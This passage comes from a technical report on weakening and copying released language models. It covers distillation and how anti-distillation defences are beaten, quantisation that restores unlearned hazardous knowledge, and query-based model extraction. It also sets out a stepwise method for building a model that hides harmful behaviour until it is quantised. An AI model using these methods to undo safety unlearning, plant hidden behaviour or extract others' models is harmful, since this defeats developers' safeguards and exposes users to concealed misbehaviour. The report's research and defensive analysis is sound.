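| Teacher | 62.5 | 65.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| Student before distillation | 52.6 | 29.7 | 41.3 | 34.4 |
| After off-policy distillation | 46.5 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 38.9 |
| After on-policy distillation | 50.2 | 45.7 | 49.5 | 39.2 |
| After distillation from an adjusted teacher | 61.5 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 40.0 |

Ordinary distillation made the Qwen student worse at maths. The results in the last row are much better because Zhan and colleagues first retrained the teacher, rewarding it for correct answers to which a small model would also assign high probability. The Qwen student then came within a percentage point of the original teacher in maths, with about a fifth of the parameters, but was 11 points behind on MMLU-Pro. Only someone with the teacher's weights can retrain it this way, and the retraining usually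 takes more compute than the distillation.

Attackers can also keep training a student after distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave more accurate students than either method alone, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Distillation let the students solve more problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made them solve those problems reliably.

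When Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation and reinforcement learning separately, reinforcement learning usually worked better. DeepSeek had found the opposite. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on the maths test when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% after distillation. The results probably differ because of the teachers, since R1 was far stronger than its students, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

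### Abilities that the teacher doesn't show

A student can learn only from what the teacher does on the attacker's inputs. This limits distillation as an attack on a model with a locked ability, which the model has but won't display without permission. The closest evidence is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025). They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard "unlearning" methods. A little further training on Korean text quickly restored it.

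They then distilled the suppressed model into a student with random initial weights and gave it the same Korean training. The student learned much more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. They got similar results with a model whose ability to multiply and divide they had suppressed.

The weights a student model starts with matter a lot. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model to imitate an English-only model. Its outputs came to match the English-only model's almost perfectly, but it relearned Korean quickly because the ability was still in its weights.

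An attacker who distils a locked model into a randomly initialised student will probably get a copy without the locked ability. If the student starts as a pruned copy of the locked model instead, it might keep some of that ability, which a little further training could bring out. Lee and colleagues didn't test pruning, but they did add random noise to the suppressed model's weights before distilling into it. With more noise, the lost ability was harder to recover, but repairing the model took more compute. Lightly pruned copies are therefore the most likely to keep the locked ability.

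The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little of the teacher's safety training. If an attacker never asks for anything the teacher would refuse, the student's training data contains no refusals to imitate.

### Teachers built to resist distillation

Some researchers have tried to make teachers whose answers are good to use but bad to learn from. Ma and colleagues built the first "nasty teachers", which were image classifiers. They trained a network to minimise:

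- (error on the correct labels) − ω · (difference from a normal network's probabilities)

The constant ω balances the two goals. The network learned to put the right class first while giving misleading probabilities to the other classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the nasty teacher scored 77.4%, the same as a normal one. MobileNetV2, a small network, scored 69.1% when trained alone, 73.1% with the normal teacher, and 3.5% with the nasty one. A larger student lost less than three points.

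Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, improved learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) describes another attack, which averages the teacher's responses over all pictures in a class to smooth out the misleading peaks. More simply, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and keep only the teacher's top answer, which is right as often as before. The student loses the benefit of soft targets but can still train on those answers as labels.

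Zhan and colleagues reversed their adjustment to make language models that resist distillation. They rewarded the teacher for correct answers to which a small model would assign a low probability. The altered Qwen3-8B scored 65.1% in maths, slightly better than the original, but its student's score fell from 52.6% to 21.5%.

It isn't clear why this works. Zhan and colleagues attribute the collapse to misleading grades and a larger gap between teacher and student. But on MMLU-Pro, their measures of both barely changed for the Qwen pair, and the student still dropped from 29.7% to 12.3%. The main experiments also use standard distillation, without an attacker who adapts to the defence. So although the effect is large, they are weak evidence of security.

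*Antidistillation sampling* leaves the teacher's weights alone and changes how it picks tokens. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use two copies of a small stand-in for the student, called the proxy. They shift the weights of one copy slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task. The teacher then samples tokens with probabilities proportional to the exponential of:

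- log p_T(token) / τ + λ · [log p_worse(token) − log p_proxy(token)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the shift and λ is the strength of the defence. For small shifts, if a token becomes more probable as the proxy gets worse, training on that token makes the proxy worse. The method can therefore steer the teacher towards text that harms a student trained on it, without running any training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the teacher could still get 70% right while training on its text left the student worse than it would have been without the teacher.

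That result was for an attacker who asked each question once and trained on every answer unchanged. Libon and colleagues found that the altered answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages was enough to raise the student's score above its level before distillation, at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful. At the weaker settings, asking roughly twice as many times and retrying questions that got wrong answers recovered almost all the lost accuracy. Making the teacher begin each answer with the word "First" added about five more points.

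Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, gave more weight in training to the answers that helped the student most. They tried this against antidistillation sampling and against their own cheaper defence, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K:

| Defence | Teacher | Student, ordinary training | Student, weighted training | Time to generate |
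|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| Blending | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |

The first defence lowers the teacher's accuracy by five points and nearly triples the generation time, but it lowers the student's accuracy by only about five points against this attacker. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning closed the gap too, unless the defence was strong enough to ruin the teacher's performance.

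Newer methods change the text in other ways. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the teacher's reasoning lowered a student's score on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, close to guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only short, influential parts of the reasoning to make the changes harder to notice. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) uses only prompts, including an instruction to discuss an unrelated subject before solving the problem. Published tests can overstate how well such defences work. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares several, uses an attacker who asks each question once and doesn't filter the answers, so its results show the most protection a defence could give.

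### When the user controls the sampling

All the defences that act on the sampling or the finished text assume that the developer runs the model. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) explicitly assumes that the defender controls the distribution of the reasoning that users receive. With a released model, the user controls that distribution. Antidistillation sampling starts from the teacher's normal probabilities, so the user can compute those and leave out the added term, which is the same as setting λ to zero. Rewriting and special prompts are just as easy to omit, and an attacker can delete them in the same way as a bare permission check.

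*RAPID* (2026) proposes a defence for image generators that builds protection into the generation process, and suggests that developers of open models could use it too. But the paper says the defence may fail if an attacker reads the model's scores or intermediate features directly, which anyone with the weights can do.

Defences built into the weights remain in place when a model is released, but nasty teachers are probably still easy to get round. Ma and colleagues found that the changes were mainly in the last layer, while the features feeding into it stayed much like a normal network's. An attacker could train the student on those features, or fit a new last layer to a modest amount of labelled data. Allouah and colleagues describe DOGe (2025), a defence for language models, as training only the last layer, so it has the same weakness.

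Zhan and colleagues' altered teachers are harder to dismiss, because their training isn't confined to one layer. But the owner of a copy can train it further, and could use the published method for making a teacher easier to distil. No one has tested whether this would undo the protection, or how much compute it would take.

A developer could also put the sampling step inside secure hardware, so that users receive only finished text. Users would then have the same access as API customers with no query limit, which is enough for the attacks by Libon, Allouah and their colleagues.

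## How does quantisation make a released model cheaper, and can it undo restrictions?

Distillation requires training a student model to reproduce what the teacher can already do. Quantisation keeps the released model and rounds its weights, which makes the file smaller and usually makes the model run faster. Rounding can also bring back knowledge that the developer had tried to remove.

### Rounding a row of weights

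The usual method divides the weights into rows or groups and gives each one its own grid of evenly spaced values. The version that Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, use for k bits is:

- s = (largest absolute weight in the row) / (2^(k−1) − 1)
- q = w / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

The file contains the whole numbers q and one scale factor s per row. When the model runs, it uses s · q in place of w. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so a row whose largest weight is 0.70 has a step of 0.10:

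| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Divided by s | 7.0 | −3.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Stored number | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in use | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

No weight changes by more than half a step. The four stored numbers take up 16 bits instead of 64. The scale factor also takes up space, but if 128 weights share one 16-bit scale factor, it adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

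One large weight can make the other weights in its row less accurate. If the first weight were 7.0, the step would be 1 and the other three would all become zero. Very low precision has the same effect. With the original weights at 2 bits, the divisor is 1, so the only values on the grid are −0.70, 0 and 0.70, and the other three weights again become zero.

### What fewer bits save

By Erdil's formula, a chip running a model for one user spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 billion bytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 billion at 4 bits, so generating each token could take a quarter of the time. In practice, the chip usually has to convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which takes up some of the time saved. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the reduction from 4-bit formats at fourfold for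 memory and two- to threefold for inference cost.

A company serving hundreds of users at once saves less time, because rounding the weights doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. To speed those up, the chip has to multiply in 4 or 8 bits, so the company must also round the activations that pass between layers. Rounding the weights still reduces the memory they need, but not the memory needed for the stored numbers that represent earlier parts of a conversation.

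Quantised models can also write longer answers, which *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) describes as a hidden drawback of running reasoning models at low precision. If a 4-bit copy produced tokens 2.5 times as fast as the original but needed 25% more of them, it would finish each answer only twice as fast.

Quantisation shrinks a distilled model further. A 7-billion-parameter student stored at 4 bits per parameter is 3.5 billion bytes, a fortieth of the space its 70-billion-parameter teacher takes up at 16 bits.

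### Three ways to choose the rounded weights

Plain rounding needs no data and only a few operations per weight. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, so rounding the whole model takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating a few tokens.

Calibrated methods choose the rounded weights more carefully. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the two best known, GPTQ and AWQ, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Both run a sample of general text, often from Wikipedia, through the model. GPTQ then adjusts the weights layer by layer to make up for rounding errors. AWQ finds the weights that most affect the output and chooses scale factors that protect them.

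The third approach trains the model further while rounding its weights. A rounded weight jumps only when the underlying weight crosses a boundary, so ordinary training can't calculate which way to adjust the underlying weight. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, uses the rounded weights to compute the model's output, then calculates the update as if the rounding had not happened.

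One can express the preparation cost of each method as the number of tokens the original model could have written with the same arithmetic:

| Method | Data | Preparation cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding alone | None | A few |
| GPTQ or AWQ | A sample of S tokens | About S, plus the adjustments |
| Further training | D training tokens | About 3D, or 4D with the original as teacher |

Training on a billion tokens therefore costs as much as generating three or four billion. If the resulting model halves the cost of each token, the training pays for itself after six to eight billion tokens. A company that sells model hosting could reach that quickly. A single user probably never would, but could still save money if somebody else did the training and shared the file.

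Training helps most at very low precision. *Right On Q* (2026) proposes OnQ, which trains the rounded model on its own answers, much like on-policy distillation. On nine benchmarks, OnQ's 3-bit versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B averaged within four points of the originals. At 2 bits, OnQ beat the best alternative by more than ten points on both models, and its Qwen3-4B scored higher than every 2-bit Qwen3-8B from the other methods.

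### Quality at 8, 4 and 2 bits

Large models lose little accuracy when quantised to 8 bits, and usually not much at 4. Three papers give examples of the loss. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, quantised a copy of Llama-3-8B from which they had removed some hazardous biology knowledge. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, on 40 difficult maths problems. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested Qwen2-7B with AQLM, a method that replaces groups of weights with entries from a shared list. The last column of the table gives the quantised model's error rate divided by the original's. For the copy to count as an ε-approximation in Jain and colleagues' sense, this ratio must be at most 1 + ε.

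| Model and test | Bits per weight | Original | Quantised | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 8 | 60% | 59% | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 4 | 60% | 56% | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | 4 | 67.5% | 65.0% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | "2" (really 7.23) | 67.5% | 50.0% | 1.54 |
| Qwen2-7B, MMLU | 3.01 | 70.5% | 65.6% | 1.17 |
| Qwen2-7B, MMLU | 2.26 | 70.5% | 60.3% | 1.35 |
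| Qwen2-7B, MMLU | 1.5 | 70.5% | 34.0% | 2.24 |

The 4-bit copies are closer to their originals than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student was to R1 (a ratio of 1.36), although the tests differ. The Qwen3 row is weak evidence because the test had only 40 maths problems, and the 4-bit model got just one fewer right than the original.

The "2-bit" row's label is misleading. That copy also stores a separate list of values for each of the model's many sub-networks, which brings it to 7.23 bits per weight, more than the 4-bit copy. *ThinkBit* (2026) warns that models with the same nominal precision can differ in size by up to 50%, and compares total file sizes in bytes instead.

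Quantisation harms reasoning more than general knowledge. According to *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Qwen3-30B lost under four points on most reasoning tasks at 4 bits, but Qwen3-4B lost a lot on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems. At 3 bits, the gap between reasoning and general tests widened in every model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 2-bit models more often repeat themselves and run out of space before they finish reasoning. This effect was mild in Qwen3-32B but much stronger in Qwen3-8B.

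Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage. *ThinkBit* found 2-bit models that scored almost the same on these tests but differed by more than ten points in accuracy on reasoning tasks. An attacker who checks a copy only on MMLU may therefore overrate it, and so may a developer estimating how useful a 2-bit copy would be to a rival.

### Whether longer training makes rounding worse

Two studies from 2024 found that quantisation does more damage to models trained on more data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) fits the increase in loss with:

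- increase = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits, and the other letters are constants. Quantisation damages larger models less, and each extra bit reduces the damage by the same proportion. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding them does more harm. Past some point, further training could make the quantised model worse while the original keeps improving.

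*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) estimates the exponent a at 0.53, so ten times as many training tokens would multiply the damage from quantisation by about 3.4. But that fit uses models trained on at most about 206 billion tokens, while a modern model may be trained on 15 trillion.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes the explanation. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and in the open models the paper examined, the damage from quantisation rose abruptly at that stage, regardless of how much data the model had been trained on. In OLMo2, a fully open model, the error from 3-bit quantisation grew slowly when the learning rate fell gently and jumped when it fell steeply. Averaging the weights of several training runs brought the error below that of any single run. If this is right, how well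 a model tolerates rounding depends partly on choices the developer can make late in training.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Suppose a developer changes the third weight in the example row from 0.11 to 0.13 to help the model forget something. At 4 bits, both values round to 1, so quantisation erases the change. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.0055, so the stored number goes from 20 to 24 and the change survives.

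Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens to whole models. They used MUSE, a benchmark with one set of BBC news articles and another based on the Harry Potter novels. For each set, they started from a model trained on the texts and applied six unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, trains the model to find the unwanted text less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this more gently. They used each of these two alone and with either of two safeguards for the model's other knowledge: ordinary training on material to keep, or a penalty for changing the model's probabilities on that material. They then rounded the resulting models' weights to 8 and 4 bits.

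The table shows how closely the models could continue passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept material | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on kept material | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
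| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

With gradient ascent and the penalty, the 4-bit model could recite 89% as much as the original model rounded to 4 bits. The model that had never seen the novels didn't improve with rounding, so the rounding was restoring something still in the weights. Across the methods with safeguards, the average share of unwanted knowledge that remained rose from 21% to 83% at 4 bits. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding.

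Gradient ascent without a safeguard left nothing to recover, but it also reduced the model's score to zero on the material it was meant to keep. The safeguards make the forgetting fragile because they keep every weight close to its old value. Unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B.

Later measurements support this explanation. *QUAIL* (2026) found that standard unlearning left more than 99.9% of weights at the same 4-bit grid value as before. Sadhu and colleagues found that the average changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the grid's step. Changes that small still move some weights to a new grid value, because those weights lie next to a boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 1/47 of a step moves about 2% of them, and a change of 1/828 moves about 0.1%.

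An attacker needs no training data to undo unlearning through quantisation, and doesn't have to know what the developer removed. Quantisation also makes the model cheaper to run, so users may undo the unlearning by accident.

### How general the effect is

Some tests have found a smaller effect. Fan and colleagues repeated the test with NPO on the novels, and the score on questions about the novels rose from 2.1 to 30.3 when they quantised the model to 4 bits. They then removed knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B and tested it with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. The model treated with NPO scored 28%, close to guessing, at every precision.

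Sadhu and colleagues tried six existing methods on two models and three WMDP subjects. In 32 of the 36 combinations, 4-bit quantisation raised the score by less than four points or lowered it. The largest rise was 13 points, on questions about cyberattacks.

The difference may come from how the models learned the material. In MUSE, they learn it in an extra round of training just before unlearning, whereas they learn hazardous biology during their main training. A locked ability in a released model would probably be more like the biology, so the 83% figure may overstate what rounding alone would unlock.

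Even on MUSE, results vary between experiments. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested the same four combinations of unlearning method and safeguard on both sets of texts and found that quantising to 4 bits never increased the models' ability to recite the unwanted text. However, some of their models had forgotten very little before quantisation. On the novels, NPO with the penalty still scored 51.4 at full precision, compared with 12.4 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

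Khan and Sohel found that quantisation could partly undo unlearning in Llama-3-8B. After the model was unlearned with gradient ascent, quantisation raised its accuracy on the facts it should have forgotten from 2.8% to 26.2%. But they had rounded only the small added matrices that contained the unlearning changes. When they merged these into the main weights and used NF4, a common 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, the effect disappeared. Their 8-bit scores are zero even for methods that had removed almost nothing, which suggests that something was wrong with that test.

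### Making forgetting survive

Most of the proposed repairs make larger changes to fewer weights. SURE, by Zhang and colleagues, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most closely connected to the unwanted text. Abitante and colleagues confine the changes to low-rank matrices, which tolerate a higher learning rate, and merge these into the model before rounding. MANSU, by Sadhu and colleagues, finds the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers and enlarges any change to those layers that is smaller than the narrowest step of the NF4 grid. Khan and Sohel instead use the straight-through estimator to train the model to forget both before and after rounding.

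The scores in this table come from different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable:

| Method | Unwanted material, full precision | Same, 4 bits | Effect on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE, with gradient ascent and penalty | 16.6 | 16.4 | 35.5 at 4 bits, against 51.3 without SURE |
| Low-rank changes, with gradient ascent and penalty | 0.0 | 0.1 | 50.3 at 4 bits, against 44.1 without them |
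| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | Falls from 76.3% to 52.3% |
| Training through the rounding | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5%, against 52.1% with gradient ascent alone |

All four kept the unwanted material from returning at 4 bits. The low-rank result shows little about resistance to recovery, since the material hadn't returned in the ordinary version either. SURE prevented its return in a case where ordinary unlearning had failed, but with another safeguard it reduced the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. The method by Khan and Sohel left the model able to answer almost nothing.

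MANSU's result is better balanced, though its 39% is still well above the 25% that guessing would give. Contrary to what Sadhu and colleagues say, their minimum change doesn't quite guarantee survival, because NF4's steps are wider away from zero, and a change as large as the narrowest step can disappear inside a wider one. An attacker could also choose a coarser grid.

Other methods have had some success. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) makes large changes to a few layers, and reports only slight recovery in one model and none in two others. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning survived 4-bit GPTQ better when the training algorithm used the direction of each update but not its size. *QUAIL* requires a minimum difference in the model's output scores, which substantially reduced recovery. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning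 at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also report forgetting that lasts at 4 bits, but *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that forgetting is still generally weaker at 4 bits than at 8.

An unlearning method that survives rounding may still fail against an attacker who trains the model further. After gradient ascent had suppressed unwanted facts in a model, Khan and Sohel recovered 26.2% of them by rounding and 43.6% with 50 steps of further training. Lee and colleagues had similarly restored a model's ability in Korean with a little training.

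### Making a model hard to quantise

A developer who relies on honest inference being expensive would like a model that works at full precision and fails when anyone rounds it. Something close to this is possible. In the example row, any value between 0.05 and 0.15 for the third weight becomes 1 on the grid, so one can move the weight within that range without affecting the 4-bit model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) uses this freedom for an attack on users:

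1. Train a model to behave harmfully.
2. Work out the range within which each weight can move without changing the rounded model.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its range.

The published model then looks harmless until a user quantises it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to nine formats that people use to run models on their own computers.

A developer might use the same procedure to make the rounded model useless. But the ranges depend on the rounding method, so an attacker who knows about the trick can shift the grid or use a different number of bits. The attacker also has the working full-precision model and can use it as a teacher to repair the rounded one.

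Brown and colleagues tried a more general defence, meant to stop thieves from shrinking a model's file to smuggle it out of a data centre. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with an added penalty on correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, since less correlated rows look more random and are harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%. The penalty would probably do even less against plain rounding, which treats each weight separately and doesn't use those correlations.

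Their results also show that a smaller file doesn't always make a model cheaper to run. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per weight, then expanded it and trained it on a billion tokens. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, against 56.5% for the original. But the expanded model had as many full-precision weights as the original, so it cost as much to run.

An effective defence against quantisation would be expensive for honest users, many of whom quantise because they lack the memory for the full model. A hospital that could have run a 70-billion-parameter model in 35 billion bytes would need four times as much memory, and would get slower answers for as long as it used the model. An attacker with enough compute could repair a rounded copy once and share it. Users who want to preserve refusals when they quantise may also have to give up some of the memory savings, which attackers have no reason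 to do. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that most quantisation methods made models less safe in Korean and Arabic, and that keeping the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits helped.

Developers can remove most of the incentive to quantise a model by releasing it at 4 bits. An attacker who then goes down to 2 bits halves the memory at best, instead of quartering it, and quality falls sharply at that precision. The developer can also test any unlearning on the exact weights that users will receive. But honest users get the 4-bit savings too, so this doesn't help a developer whose scheme depends on making the free version slow.

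## What can be copied from a model through its answers alone, and can that be priced or stopped?

A developer who keeps a model's weights on a server, or seals them inside secure hardware, still has to give out answers. Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. Distillation from sampled text is one form of this. An attacker can work out every weight of a very simple model from a few queries. Researchers have recovered only a single layer of large language models this way, but an attacker can still copy much of what such a model does. In 2026, American developers reported campaigns to do this with millions of queries.

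### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish three aims. If f is the model under attack (the victim) and g is the copy, the attacker may want:

- *task accuracy*: g(x) is the correct answer as often as possible, on questions from the intended task
- *fidelity*: g(x) is similar to f(x) as often as possible, on questions from some chosen distribution
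- *functional equivalence*: g(x) = f(x) for every possible x

A commercial rival wants task accuracy and has no use for the victim model's mistakes. Someone trying to get a message past a spam filter wants fidelity, because practising on a copy helps only if the messages that fool it also fool the real filter. Jain and colleagues' risk measures task accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues' test for a free-standing copy measures fidelity.

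How many queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what data they already have. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks on a classifier of house-number photographs that was 96.2% accurate. An attacker with similar photographs needed 8,000 queries to train a copy that was 97.2% accurate. An attacker with no real photographs, who had to generate artificial ones, used two million queries to reach 95.3%.

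### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Functional equivalence is easiest to achieve with a logistic model, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability P. Rearranging its formula gives:

- log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

There are d + 1 unknowns, and each answer supplies one linear equation, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough. With two inputs, three queries will do:

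| Query | Answer P | log(P / (1 − P)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

So the weights are 2 and −1. A plain linear model is even easier to copy, because its output is already the right-hand side of the equation.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that models on commercial services could be copied through their answers. With 650 queries over 70 seconds, they copied a model for recognising handwritten digits that was hosted on Amazon's machine-learning service.

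Rounding the answers doesn't help much. If the model in the table gave its probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker would get weights of 1.95 and −0.98. Giving only the predicted class, yes or no, hides more, but the attacker can still search for the point where the answer changes. Each query halves the interval that contains this point, so twenty queries narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that this is active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples it wants labelled. An attacker can therefore use any good active-learning algorithm. They conclude that the defender may have to give less accurate answers to prevent copying.

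Some services make extraction easier by explaining their decisions. For instance, a service may give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. This reveals where the model's boundary between rejection and approval is. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* describes algorithms that use such explanations to copy decision trees and random forests with provably perfect fidelity.

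### Finding the kinks in a neural network

Many neural networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Its graph is flat for negative z and rises in a straight line for positive z, with a kink at zero. The graph of a network built from ReLUs is therefore made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and each kink reveals something about one unit inside the network.

A network with one input and one unit might compute 3 · max(0, 2x − 1). Its output is zero until x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker can see where the kink is and how much the slope changes, but can't tell whether 6 is 3 × 2 or 6 × 1, because doubling the weight after the unit and halving the weight and bias before it leaves the output the same. The attacker therefore can't determine the original weights exactly, but doesn't need them for functional equivalence.

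For a larger network, the attack goes layer by layer:

1. Move along a straight line through the space of inputs, and find the points where the slope of the output changes.
2. At each of these points, measure how much the slope changes in every input direction. For a unit in the first layer, the changes are proportional to its incoming weights.
3. Determine on which side of the kink the unit is active. This takes extra work, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend by the same amount in the same place.
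4. Use the recovered layer to calculate what the next layer receives, and repeat.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries, in under an hour. But in some networks, their method for step 3 had to try every combination of signs, which is infeasible for a layer with hundreds of units. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) found a polynomial-time method for this step and tested it on a network with 1.2 million parameters. They assumed that steps 1 and 2 had already succeeded, but in practice those steps tended to fail after about three layers. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues fixed several causes of that failure and consistently extracted at least eight layers. Also in 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues recovered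 nearly a million parameters from a network that returned only its predicted class.

These methods don't carry over to language models. The attacks need an activation function with sharp kinks and inputs that can change by tiny amounts, but language models usually have a smooth activation function such as SiLU and take whole tokens as input. Language models are also much larger, and even a fairly small one like Llama-3-8B has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the network in the 2024 test.

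### The last layer of a production model

The final layer of a language model is much easier to attack because it is a plain matrix multiplication. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and the final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each token. In OpenAI's ada model, h has 1,024 entries and there are about 50,000 tokens, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns of W.

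Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). If an attacker collects the lists of scores for more than 1,024 different prompts, standard linear algebra shows that only 1,024 of the lists are independent, and that number is the length of h. The same calculation gives W, but with its columns mixed together by an unknown 1,024-by-1,024 matrix.

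OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of only a few top tokens, not all the scores, but it let customers add a bias to any token. The researchers could add a large bias to a token to push it into the top few, read its probability and then subtract the bias. Extracting the final layers of ada and a second model, babbage, cost less than $20. The researchers estimated that extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

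The attack revealed the model's width, which OpenAI had kept secret, but a final layer can't produce answers without the layers before it. An attacker who wants a working copy of a language model has to aim for task accuracy, which means distillation.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The companies mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

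Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic used internet addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests to identify who was behind the accounts. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

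Other American developers made similar complaints. In a memo to a House committee that month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, as Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

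Anthropic's later figures are much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the numbers from a report that Anthropic published in September. Because the periods differ, the last column gives a daily average:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
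| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
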